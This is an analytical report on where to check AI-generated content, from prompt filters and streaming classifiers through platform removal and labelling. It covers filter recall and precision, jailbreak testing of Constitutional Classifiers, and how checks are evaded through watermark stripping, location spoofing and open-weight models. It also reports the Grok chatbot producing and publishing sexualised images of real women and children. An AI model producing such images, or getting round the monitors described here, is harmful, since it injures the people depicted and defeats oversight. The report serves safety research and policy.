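# Where to monitor AI output: at the generator, on the platform, or both

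## The path from a model to an audience, and where a monitor can act

Monitoring AI output means checking what an AI system produces and stepping in when the check finds something harmful. The output may be text, a picture, a video or an action the system takes on a computer. A *monitor* is any automated or human check that scores content and can trigger a response such as blocking, rewriting, review or removal. Examples include a program that scores every finished video for sexual content and withholds those above a set score, and a moderator who works through user reports.

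The company that provides the AI system can check the request and the response before the user receives anything (generator-side filtering). The social network or video site where the user posts the result can remove it, label it, show it to fewer people, limit sharing or ban the account (platform intervention). *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here* (Gahntz, 2023) points out that AI moderation could take place in the model, in a filter added to it, in an app built on it, or at the site that hosts the model for download. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) counts twenty ways to monitor, verify or control a model while people are using it. Fifteen of them already rest on technology in commercial use, though they differ widely in how well they withstand a determined opponent. Where to add the next check depends on what a monitor can know and do at each point.

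### From prompt to audience

A check can act at seven points between the request to a generator and the last viewer, and a fabricated video of a politician can illustrate them. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a short clip, apparently made with AI, in which a Labour councillor in Scotland seems to say that refugees are welcome even if they commit rape. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), a ruling by the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes what happened after the upload. OpenAI and Google have published documents on how their generators handle requests for such content, which cover the steps before an upload.

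| Point | Who acts | What the monitor has to go on | What it can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | AI provider | The request, any uploaded images, the user's history | Whether the video comes into existence |
| Response while the model writes it | AI provider | Partial text, reasoning steps, planned actions | The rest of the response, but not the part already delivered |
| Finished response | AI provider | The whole content, together with the prompt | Whether the user receives it |
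| Later review of logs and accounts | AI provider | Many requests from one user over time | The user's future access, but not files already delivered |
| Upload | Platform | The content, the caption, the poster's record and followers | Whether and how the post appears |
| First minutes of sharing | Platform | Early viewers, reshares, comments and reports | The audience still to come |
| Late removal | Platform, sometimes on a court's order | The full spread, complaints, fact-checks | Later views, but not copies elsewhere |

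The prompt is the earliest point at which a monitor can stop a particular item, although a provider can also withhold an ability from everyone. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a video model that can change what people in a clip say, an ability the company restricted while working out how to offer it safely. When an ability is available to users, a filter checks their prompts. Google Cloud's guidelines for Veo, another Google video generator, list a "celebrity" category that rejects requests for a photorealistic likeness of a prominent person. Such a filter could easily miss a local councillor, whom few people outside her area would recognise. It can also block requests that nobody would object to, because a prompt does not show whether the person has agreed. In *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, a post on Google's developer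 forum, a company complained that it could not make videos of an artist who had signed a licence with it.

Chatbots often show their text as they produce it, so a monitor that runs during generation can cut a response off partway. Besides the visible text, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list a model's internal computations and its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before they answer, among the places a monitor can look. Monitoring during generation matters little for the councillor's video, which a generator would deliver as a finished file. For agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, it may be the last useful chance to intervene, since an agent can send an email or make a purchase long before it reports back. Some developers therefore make the user confirm an agent's plan before it acts, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) noted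 in *International AI Safety Report*.

Once the response is finished, the monitor can check the content itself. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes a video generator whose monitors scanned frames, scene descriptions and audio transcripts. A transcript would contain the councillor's invented sentence even if the user had disguised the request. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for the image generator ChatGPT Images 2.0 shows how much checking the image adds to checking the prompt. OpenAI gave the generator prompts designed to produce forbidden images, and an automated grader judged that 685 of the resulting images broke the rules. The prompt check caught 529 of these (77.2%), the image check caught 598 (87.3%), and at least one of the two caught 658 (96.1%).

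These percentages measure *recall*, the share of harmful items that a monitor flags. Flagging 598 out of 685 harmful items is a recall of 87.3%. Recall alone is a poor measure of a monitor, because one that blocked everything would score 100%. Judging a monitor also requires counting its *false alarms*, the harmless items it flags or blocks. In *Request for Allowlist*, for instance, a developer reported that Google's celebrity filter kept rejecting original avatars that depicted no real person.

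The *base rate* is the share of all checked items that are harmful. If 1,000 of 100,000 finished videos break a rule, the base rate is 1%. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and it depends on the base rate as well as on recall and false alarms. For forbidden political persuasion, OpenAI measured a recall of 95.52% and found that 98.67% of harmless videos passed. If those rates held for the 100,000 videos, the monitor would stop about 955 harmful videos and 1,317 harmless ones, so its precision would be 42%. At a lower base rate, the same monitor would have lower precision.

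A monitor at this point still has no audience to examine. The same clip might stay on the user's phone or be posted to Facebook the night before an election. OpenAI conceded that classifiers, programs that sort content into categories, cannot easily detect deception that depends heavily on context.

Reviewing logs after delivery lets the provider see a user's activity over a longer period. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person who wants to start a car without its key, and who asks in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch and in another which wires must touch. Neither question looks alarming alone, but a reviewer who can see the account's whole history could connect them. For biological risks, OpenAI combines automated review of conversations with human reviewers and suspends some accounts that show a pattern of misuse. Suspension does not affect material the user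 has already saved. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries also intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not.

All four provider checks disappear when someone runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on their own computer. Bengio and colleagues point out that the original developer then has no control over how people use or alter it. Businesses that build on open models can add filters, but *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) observes that most closed models offered as an online service already include some, so developers who choose open models have more of this work to do themselves. A person making a smear video at home has no reason to add filters, so the first possible check on the video is at upload.

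At upload, the platform has the context of the post but not the prompt that produced the video. In the councillor's case, the video sat in an album whose caption, according to Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), accused her of tax evasion without evidence. A platform also knows the poster's past violations and number of followers. If the provider put a mark in the file, the platform may also recover some information from the generator. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Verify tool found a watermark in a clip on the social network X, showing that it was made with OpenAI's tools. However, fairly simple editing can remove or forge such marks, and a label on one platform may not follow the video to the next. In September 2026, a TikTok user posted a fabricated clip of Vladimir Putin shouting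 in parliament, labelled as containing AI-generated media. In December, an account on X presented the same scene as real, as Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Putin Shouting And Screaming In Parliament* (2026) found.

Platforms have relied heavily on the honesty of the person posting. TechSpot reported that Meta's AI labels often depend on users disclosing that they used AI or on staff escalating a post for special review. The Oversight Board (2026) has urged Meta to attach information about a file's origin at scale and to invest in better detection. X was testing automatic detection and tagging in November 2026, according to *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026).

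Sharing produces information that did not exist before. A *cascade* is the tree of reshares that grows from one original post. If one person reshares the councillor's video and three friends reshare it from that person, the original and the four reshares form one cascade. *Reach* is the number of different people who see a piece of content, so someone who watches the video three times adds three views but only one to its reach. *Content half-life* is the time a post takes to gather half of its eventual engagement or direct reshares. If a post eventually gets 1,000 direct reshares and the first 500 take two hours, its half-life is two hours.

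In the first minutes, a platform can use these early signs to slow a post's spread or move it up the queue for human review. But posts can go unreviewed when the queue is too long. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook* describes an edited protest video, not an AI-made one, that Meta's automated systems flagged as possible misinformation and showed to fewer users outside the United States. Fact-checkers never reviewed it because they had too many posts waiting, and it reached about 100,000 people.

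Late removal happens after a complaint, a fact-check or a court order has been processed. Two people, one of them the councillor, reported the Facebook video. Meta's systems did not prioritise it for human review, and no human at Meta looked at it when both appealed. One of them then appealed to the Oversight Board, which took the case in May 2026 and ordered removal on 17 September, about ten months after the upload. By then the album and video had more than 5,000 views and more than ten shares. The *takedown delay*, the time from publication to removal, includes any period before anyone noticed the post. It can last weeks even when a court acts quickly. Prokerala's *Delhi HC directs takedown of AI-generated videos targeting former Union Minister Shervani* (2026) reports on two videos that an Indian politician said were AI fabrications. They were posted on 13 July 2026, and on 4 August the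 Delhi High Court gave Meta 36 hours to remove them. The court also allowed the politician to go back to Meta if anyone uploaded them again.

One company can run both the generator and the platform. The Sora app had its own social feed, and OpenAI applied stricter limits to videos in the feed than to videos in general, took reports from viewers and penalised accounts. But if a user downloaded a Sora video and posted it on Facebook, OpenAI had no control over that copy. The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026* gave 26 April 2026 as the app's last day.

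### Three kinds of harm

How much a late check can save depends on when an item does its damage. Write an item's expected total harm as

*H = D + S(R)*

where *D* is the harm that follows from creating the item and delivering it to the first user, and *S(R)* is the harm that grows with its reach, *R*.

Some harm happens at first delivery, and *D* accounts for nearly all of it. Instructions for making a poison can cause harm if they reach just one capable reader. OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT Images 2.0 would draw infographics that could help a novice make dangerous substances, and a bioweapons expert judged a limited number of them accurate enough to possibly help. Harmful medical advice to a single user can also do its damage at delivery, as can an agent that deletes files or sends money. All of these can cause harm without appearing on a social network.

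False news does more harm as it reaches more people. The person who fabricates a politician's speech knows it is false, so *D* is close to zero and the harm comes from the people who later believe it. The harm from the councillor's video is mostly of this kind, although she may well have suffered from it while the audience was still small.

A sexual image of a real person violates that person even if only its maker ever sees it, and each further viewer adds to the injury. Both harms are large, which is a reason to check as early as possible, but often no provider is in a position to do so. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

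People also disagree about which items are harmful. A majority of the Oversight Board wanted the councillor's video removed as hate speech against refugees, while a minority considered it political speech about her views. If it had not been hate speech, a majority would have kept it up with a "High Risk AI" label. Any figure for base rate, precision or recall therefore depends on whose definition of harm is used.

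### Where the next unit of monitoring should go

*Preventable harm* is the part of an item's expected total harm that has not yet happened when a monitor acts. Suppose a false video would eventually reach 5,000 people, each viewer adds the same harm, and the platform removes it after 4,000 have watched. A fifth of the harm was preventable. If the person who asked for dangerous instructions already has them, the preventable part may be close to zero.

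The question can then be put exactly: where does one more unit of monitoring prevent the most harm for its cost? A unit might be an hour of a reviewer's time or a fixed sum spent on a better classifier. For each of the seven points, the comparison is

*(extra harmful items caught × preventable harm per item) ÷ (running cost + cost of extra false alarms)*

The consequences of a false alarm differ from point to point, and they affect how readily a monitor should flag. Overlap between checks matters as much, because a new check adds only what the others miss. In OpenAI's image test, the prompt check caught 529 forbidden images on its own, but the image check had missed only 60 of those. Adding the prompt check to a system that already checks finished images raised recall by 8.8 percentage points, though it also saves the expense of generating images that the image check would block. A platform's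 check on the same material would likewise have to be judged by what it catches that the provider's filters missed, and by how many people have seen it by then.

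## The case for stopping harmful output at the generator

When a provider blocks a harmful item before delivery, it prevents all the harm the item would have done, which is both terms in the formula *H = D + S(R)*. Even a perfect check at upload cannot prevent *D*. Nobody has seen or saved the blocked item, so there are no copies to find on other sites. The provider also has evidence that a platform rarely receives, especially the prompt. A request to undress the woman in an attached photograph shows what the user wants more clearly than the resulting picture, which may not reveal that she never posed for it.

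Child-safety groups have argued strongly for this approach. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), which the non-profit published with the organisation All Tech Is Human and companies including Hugging Face and Stability AI, recommends that providers check both prompts and outputs for abuse material. It rates the expected impact as "significant", the higher of its two grades, and the scope as "narrow", meaning that one company can act without waiting for others. One reason for the recommendation is the volume of material that investigators already search for children who are in danger now. Reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children contained over 88 million files in 2022 and over 100 million in 2023, and photorealistic synthetic images give investigators more to search. Prompt filters can prevent images that would add to this work even if a platform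 found, removed and reported them.

Thorn recommends this kind of filtering only for closed models, where the provider can see prompts and outputs. For open models, it instead advises developers to keep pictures of children out of any training dataset that includes adult sexual content, because a model can combine the two.

Some legal writers want regulators to adopt the same priority. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* separates content regulation, which deals with outputs through measures such as removal and labelling, from capability regulation, which limits what a system can do. It argues that moderators' work grows with the number of harmful items, and that removing images does not make new ones harder to produce. It concludes that regulators should "move upstream and govern capabilities at the model level". The argument is strongest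 where anyone can produce the harmful item by typing a sentence. It is weaker for a single elaborate fake that took a week to make, since a moderator who removes it may not see another for some time.

### How the filters work and how long they take

A prompt filter is a classifier that reads the request before the model starts to answer. It scores the request, often separately for each category of harm, and the system refuses if a score passes a set threshold. Every user waits for this check before seeing the first word. Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, measured about 0.008 seconds per prompt for a small classifier on their own hardware. Calls to a remote moderation service averaged between one and just over two seconds, most of it network time.

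The main weakness of a prompt filter is that harm depends on how the model responds. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested 6,000 prompts on seven open-weight models. Another model judged the responses, after its judgements were compared with those of two people on a sample. The prompts came from public collections that labelled 53% of them malicious, but only 8.5% drew a harmful response from any of the seven models. Of those 509 prompts, 18 drew one from all seven. A filter strict enough to protect the weakest model would therefore block many prompts that a better model handles safely.

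The gap comes partly from how "malicious" was defined. About five in six of the malicious labels marked attempts to override a model's instructions, which need not involve a dangerous request. But including the response also helped when Mishra and colleagues trained classifiers on their own definition of harm. For four of the five classifiers, precision rose from 46–49% with the prompt alone to 58–64% with the response included. They trained all five on prompts and responses together, so a classifier built for prompts alone might have done better.

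A streaming monitor checks the response while the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a classifier runs after every token (a word or piece of a word). Each time, it estimates from the text so far how likely the complete response is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the response. Until then, the user sees words arrive almost as usual.

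How much the user has received by then depends on how early the classifier detects the harm. Mishra and colleagues found that after reading 30% of a response, their classifiers reached about 85–95% of their full-response score on a measure that combines precision and recall. Stopping at that point withholds most of a long set of instructions, but a threat may be complete in its first sentence. Software errors can also delay the stop. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, one let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a response.

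A response filter checks the finished item, so it has the most evidence of the three to work with, but a chatbot that uses one must either hold back its text until the check ends or show the text and risk withdrawing it. Hu and colleagues' small classifier took about 0.012 seconds to run the check, so most of the extra wait comes from holding back the text. Users receive pictures and video as finished files anyway, so for those the filter adds only the time for the check.

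According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose what its slower reasoning-based monitor examines, and sometimes runs that monitor asynchronously so that users don't have to wait for the verdict. But a check that finishes after delivery loses the main advantage of monitoring at the generator, which is that harmful output can be stopped before it reaches the user.

### What constant checking costs

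Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on the burden of checking everything with its Constitutional Classifiers. They are named after a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, the list permits explaining the properties of household chemicals but forbids purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes thousands of sample conversations from the list, and the classifiers train on these after they are translated and rephrased. If a new danger appears, the company can change the list and generate new examples.

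The first system paired a prompt filter with a streaming monitor. Sharma and colleagues tested it against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The model refused over 95% of them with the system in place, compared with 14% without it. The system also increased refusals on real Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

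*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which reads each response together with the prompt that led to it. A passage that looks innocent alone may be recognisable as harmful beside the request. This "exchange classifier" cut the rate of serious failures in testing by about half, from 0.0187 to 0.0089 per thousand attempts. The second figure rests on only two failures, and the new classifier was also larger than the previous response classifier, so seeing the prompt may not account for all of the gain. It used 50% more computing than the system it replaced.

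Most of the reduction in computation came from checking in stages. A lightweight first check screens everything and passes suspicious conversations to a classifier that needs more computation. The first check never blocks anyone by itself, so its false alarms use computing time but don't turn users away. In the final design, the first check is a *probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers that the model already computes as it writes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

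Two choices in training keep the probe from stopping harmless responses. First, training uses the probe's average score over 16 consecutive tokens, so one odd word has little effect. Second, it gives most weight to the places where the probe's score for harm is highest. Suppose two responses share a harmless opening and only one later turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout the opening, because half of the examples that begin that way end badly. With the weighting, the probe can give the opening a low score and raise it when the text turns dangerous.

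If the probe's score passes a threshold, the larger classifier reads the conversation too, and the system combines the two raw scores:

*z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)*

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real traffic to the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, where a new system scores traffic alongside the one in service. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic on to the next stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. It needed 3.5% of the computing that the earlier classifiers had used. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the computing for traffic to another of its models, Claude Opus 4.0. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious failure.

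Anthropic describes the new refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. Much of that drop came before the new design, since the older system in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison refused only 0.073% of traffic. The redesign's larger achievement was to make constant checking cheap, which weakens the argument that providers cannot afford it. The refusal rate is harder to generalize to other subjects, because these classifiers look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few ordinary conversations come near. Even here, the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. A filter for nudity or political deception would face far more borderline material.

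### Where to put the filter

Hu and colleagues, who work at Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire, compared the positions directly in July 2026. Trained annotators wrote 1,250 prompts about sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm, and OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 answered them. People labelled every prompt and response. The researchers applied Microsoft's commercial moderation filter to the prompt, the response or both, and recorded what the user would have seen. They repeated the test on 5,654 public prompts from the ToxicChat collection, with GPT-5 as the generator, a different filter and automated graders.

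The two main measures are *usefulness*, the share of all conversations that end with a harmless, relevant response on the screen, and *harmful exposure*, the share that end with a harmful one.

| Arrangement | Usefulness, 1,250 conversations | Harmful exposure, 1,250 conversations | Usefulness, 5,654 public prompts | Harmful exposure, 5,654 public prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 94.00% | 3.68% | 95.79% | 1.33% |
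| Prompt filter only | 47.84% | 1.28% | 84.31% | 0.28% |
| Response filter only | 85.68% | 2.40% | 92.55% | 0.62% |
| Both filters | 45.84% | 0.96% | 83.20% | 0.19% |
| Response filter with rewriting | 95.04% | 2.40% | 95.99% | 0.62% |

Filtering only the response preserved far more useful answers than filtering the prompt, probably because the models already handled most harmful requests safely and the filter had to catch only the remaining failures. In the set of 1,250, using the prompt filter instead of the response filter prevented 14 more harmful responses but lost 473 useful ones.

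That trade-off harms people with innocent questions less than it appears to. Hu and colleagues counted a refusal as useful if it addressed the request, but never counted a standard block message as useful. The prompt filter blocked 622 conversations, and annotators had judged the prompt harmless in only 41 of them. Most of the lost usefulness therefore came from blocking safe replies to harmful prompts. Those replies can still be valuable, because someone who writes about harming themselves may need a considered answer more than anyone else in the sample.

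No position is best for every purpose, so Hu and colleagues propose that an operator first decide how much harmful exposure it will accept. If that ceiling is *c*, the rule is

*choose the arrangement with the highest usefulness among those with harmful exposure ≤ c*

With a ceiling of 2.5% on the first set, all three arrangements that only block qualify, and the response filter alone is the best choice because it is the most useful. At 2% the response filter alone no longer qualifies, and the prompt filter alone is the best choice. At 1% the operator needs both filters, and at 0.5% none of the three arrangements qualifies. On the public prompts the order was the same, but the response filter alone qualified at any ceiling of 0.62% or higher.

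The right ceiling depends on the harm. A provider might tolerate crude insults at a rate that would be reckless for instructions on making a poison. For harms as serious as the latter, the study supports using two filters despite the lost answers. A provider that still exceeds its ceiling has to improve the filters or withhold the ability.

Rewriting flagged responses can keep more answers without removing the response filter. When the filter flags a response, two lightweight classifiers identify its subject and decide whether to rewrite it or replace it with a refusal suited to the request. A small language model then writes the new version, and the original filter checks it. If the filter flags that version too, the user gets a block message. Of 120 flagged responses in the first set, 117 passed the second check, and human reviewers judged all 117 safe and relevant. Usefulness rose from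 85.68% to 95.04%, slightly above the level with no filter.

Rewriting did not change the 30 harmful responses that the filter had missed, so exposure stayed at 2.40%. An operator that required exposure below that level could not use this arrangement. In a review of 109 rewritten responses, 72 declined the request and 37 kept some of the original substance. Rewriting also removed details of crisis services from some replies on subjects close to self-harm. The extra step took an average of 0.47 seconds for each flagged response, not counting the second check. It took 13.8 seconds when a large language model did the sorting instead of the lightweight classifiers.

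These percentages can't be assumed to hold for an ordinary chatbot, because the annotators deliberately wrote many harmful prompts. Hu and colleagues also replayed 150,454 real inputs collected over two days. Removing the prompt filter while keeping the response filter reduced blocks on harmless requests from 0.1183% to 0.0931% of inputs, and raised the harmful share of displayed responses from 0.0785% to 0.0798%. That is about 38 fewer harmless requests blocked and two more harmful responses displayed, although privacy rules prevented anyone from checking the automated labels by hand.

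Both sets consisted of single questions and answers, and in each the researchers used the same filter for prompts and responses. A filter built for long responses, or a generator that is worse at refusing, might change how prompt and response filtering compare. The response filter could also lose its advantage with agents, which may act before it runs, so the operator has to check the instruction or the action itself. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI monitors all tool use by its Astra model outside the company for signs of misaligned behaviour, which takes significant computing power.

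### Grok and the images on X

In late 2025 and early 2026, Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, generated harmful images and published them on the social network X in the same step. xAI owns X, and Grok has an account there. Users could tag the account in a post, attach a photograph of a real person and ask for changes, and the altered picture could appear on the network. One company therefore controlled both the finished-response check and the upload check, which usually belong to separate companies.

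Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes images of children undressed, in sexualised positions and sometimes suffering physical harm. Citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, she reports that Grok produced and X carried at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. Computer Weekly reports that the research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. The group found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Minimal attire can include a swimsuit, so the 53% figure does not measure how many images were illegal. Bengio and colleagues caution that there is still limited systematic data on how common AI-made intimate imagery is.

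X's first publicly reported measures were on the platform. Bloomberg's *Musk's X Probed by UK Over Grok's Thousands of Sexualized Images* (2026) noted on 12 January that X had said it was removing illegal content and suspending accounts. These steps came after publication and did not stop the next user from making the same request. By 15 January, according to Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, X had told it of measures to stop people from using the Grok account to create intimate images of others, which moved the restriction to the generator.

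X also blocked certain prompts in some countries, a measure the Just Security essay describes as obviously inadequate. Someone in a country without the restriction can still make a picture of a woman in Britain, and it can reach people she knows within minutes. Users can also disguise their location. A restriction on generation protects the person in the picture only if it applies wherever the user is, so the essay calls for X to apply its prompt bans worldwide.

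It is unclear how far the restrictions reduced the number of images. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such material was still available on Grok. The clean-up was therefore incomplete, but pictures still online in June may date from before the restrictions. In July, the Labour MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). Her case tests whether an AI company is liable for what its system produces. Neither the report nor the lawsuit measures the number of images before and after the restrictions, so the Grok episode is stronger evidence of the danger of leaving generation unchecked than of how well the later checks worked.

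The investigations have moved slowly by comparison. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later to establish whether the company had met its duties under the Online Safety Act. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* explains that the Act requires platforms to protect users from illegal content. On 3 February, Ofcom set out the limits of the Act for AI chatbots. The Act places duties on services, and it applied to X because Grok was part of a social network. In mid-October, Ofcom was still publishing updates on the Grok investigation. French prosecutors have also opened an inquiry.

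On 3 December, Vergnolle was still calling the European Commission's investigation of the affair a "critical stress test" for the Digital Services Act. That week, an EU ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs took effect. The ban is capability regulation in Just Security's sense, because it targets the tool and does not depend on anyone finding a particular image.

### The objection from unknown use

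One objection is that a provider cannot know what a user will do with an output. A realistic picture of a politician might illustrate a satire or support a lie. If the provider blocks everything that someone could misuse, it will turn away many people with good reasons for asking.

Some content is illegal or harmful however it is used, so a provider can block it without predicting who will see it. A sexual image of a child is illegal in many countries whatever its maker intends, and an intimate image of an adult made without consent is already a harm when it is delivered. Just Security argues that regulators could act quickly over Grok because people already agreed that such images were wrong, and only the method of producing them was new.

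The essay draws on product safety law to address abilities that have both good and bad uses. It rejects the dual-use defence when the harmful use is foreseeable and severe and proportionate controls could reduce it. It gives the example of explosives, which have legitimate uses but which nobody may put in a consumer product. The comparison leaves room for controls short of a ban. For instance, the company that could not make videos of an artist it had under licence needed a way to prove its permission. A provider that accepted such proof could grant the company's request and still refuse requests from strangers.

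A provider can also learn more about a user's purpose than the objection implies, from the request and from the account's history. For example, someone who asks for a fake news report and specifies that viewers must not realise it is fake shows an intent to deceive them.

The reply is weaker the more the harm depends on what happens after delivery. Just Security suggests that models capable of impersonating individuals or producing targeted disinformation might one day face the same scrutiny as Grok. But a user can request an invented speech by a local councillor in the same words for a comedy sketch or a smear campaign, and the resulting file may be identical. A provider that refuses both requests blocks the sketch along with the smear. If it allows both, the difference will first appear in the caption someone posts with the file.

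## The case for acting on the platform where content spreads

The case for acting on the platform starts with harms that grow with reach, such as false news, where finding an audience is harder than making the content. Whether a post does harm also depends on who posts it, to whom and with what claim. A platform can see these things and a generator usually can't, so the platform is the better place to judge. For example, the caption may be the only difference between a comedy sketch and a smear, and the platform is the first to see it.

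Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have defended most of this argument since 2023. Fisher, Howard and Kira (2024), in *Moderating Synthetic Content*, reach a similar view from the ethics of free speech. They hold AI developers responsible too, but expect the developers' safeguards to fail often, and not only with open models. If a tool allows openly fictional videos, someone can later present those videos as real.

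### Finding an audience

In *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI makes disinformation much easier to create but no easier to get into people's feeds. They give the example of a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon in 2023. The image was crude, with fence bars that blurred into each other, yet it briefly affected the stock market. An old photograph of a bombing might have worked just as well. They attribute the effect to the blue check mark on the Twitter account that posted the fake, which made it look like a real news organisation, and to reshares by verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers.

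Kapoor and Narayanan later checked the claim against the 2024 elections. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* covers every case of AI use in a worldwide collection by WIRED. In 39 of the 78 cases, nobody intended to deceive. One candidate with laryngitis, for instance, typed his remarks and had a clone of his voice read them out. For each of the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a voice actor or a video editor, and it never exceeded a few hundred dollars. They also cite a count of misinformation about the US election in which "cheap fakes", made without AI, appeared seven times more often than AI-generated content.

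They explain this by demand. People look for claims that fit what they already believe and are less sceptical when they find them, so a false story doesn't need to be well made. Additional false stories then compete for the attention of the same partisans. Kapoor and Narayanan add that this explanation may apply best to close, polarised races, where voters already get as much of this material as they want.

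The 78 cases are better evidence about deepfakes than about AI propaganda in general, because a collection of known cases tends to miss AI-written posts that readers took for ordinary ones.

### The same content can be harmless or harmful

*AI safety is not a model property*, also by Narayanan and Kapoor, illustrates the dependence on context with phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a file. The danger is in the file, which the attacker doesn't give to the model. To refuse to write such emails, a model would have to refuse to write ordinary business emails too. Stronger defences against jailbreaks, such as Anthropic's classifiers, don't solve this problem, because the attacker doesn't need to get around any safeguard.

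*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) concludes that the main defences against misuse must be "downstream" of the model, where attackers use its output. These defences include email scanners and browser warnings for phishing, and checks on people who order the materials for biological weapons. The argument therefore supports acting on social platforms only for harms that pass through them.

Disinformation passes through platforms, and a model can assist it without writing anything false. Someone could ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories, then add a misleading frame. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research that found true but misleading content did 50 times more than false content to increase vaccine hesitancy. A platform can at least see the frame, although a rule that covers only false statements would not apply to it.

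Fisher and colleagues argue that platforms should apply the same rules to all content, however people made it. Their example is a post claiming that geologists recommend eating at least one small rock a day, which is based on an answer that Google's AI search gave in 2024. A user who shares the claim to mock the AI probably does no harm, but one who presents it as advice might, and the risk would be the same if that user had made it up without AI. Special rules for AI also tend to leave gaps. Meta's earlier policy on manipulated media covered only videos of people saying words they had not said, so it did not apply to faked actions or faked audio. General rules on hate speech, intimate images and election interference already cover most of what matters.

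A single set of rules also means moderators don't have to work out whether AI made a post, which they often can't do. Disclosure still matters when it changes the post's effect. An invented confession by a politician may become satire once viewers know it is fake, but a fake intimate image is still an attack on the person it shows, even when labeled.

### What a platform can see

A platform receives the output of every generator, including open-weight models on home computers, along with photographs and edited video, while an AI provider sees only what its own users make. In *AI security policy*, the security researcher Eric Rescorla writes that safeguards on hosted models are modestly effective, but that sophisticated users can switch to open models, so defenders have to focus on the effects of misuse.

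A platform can also see accounts acting together. If 200 new accounts make the same claim about a candidate within an hour, the pattern is suspicious even if each post looks ordinary. Many of those accounts may be bots, which post without a person directing each message. Fisher and colleagues argue that harmful posts from bots are easier to restrict, because a bot has no right to free speech, so the platform has to weigh only the audience's interest in seeing the post.

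But a company can see only what happens on its own platform. Ethan Tu, the founder of Taiwan AI Labs, became suspicious of certain accounts because they were arguing in Chinese on a Taiwanese forum and in English in the United States at the same time. A company that ran only one of those sites would have seen half of the pattern. The security writer Bruce Schneier notes in *Political Disinformation and AI* that many propaganda outlets have moved from Facebook to Telegram and WhatsApp, where they are harder to identify and remove.

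Providers can also get context by reviewing an account's history. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves consider such reviews far easier than building safety into a model, partly because an analyst can match past requests to a campaign that has already appeared online. The platform has the advantage of seeing the claim and the audience while the post is still spreading.

### What a platform can do

| Tool | What the platform does | What it leaves standing |
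|---|---|---|
| Upload matching | Compares a new file's fingerprint, a short code computed from its content, with those of known harmful files | New content, and copies that differ enough to escape the match |
| Removal | Takes the post down | What people have already seen or saved, and copies elsewhere |
| Reduced visibility | Ranks the post lower or stops recommending it | The post itself, which people can still find and share |
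| Label | Adds a notice, for example that AI made the content | The content, and any harm that does not depend on deception |
| Sharing limit | Restricts how often or how widely users can pass a post on | The first audience, and copies that people upload themselves |
| Account ban | Closes the account | Other people's copies, and the chance to open a new account |

Matching works better when platforms share fingerprints. Narayanan and Kapoor propose a common store of known real, fake and deceptive media, so that a picture exposed on one platform can be recognised on others. The service Stop NCII already coordinates the removal of intimate images across several platforms when a victim requests it. The request also helps establish the lack of consent, which neither a model nor a moderator can judge from the picture.

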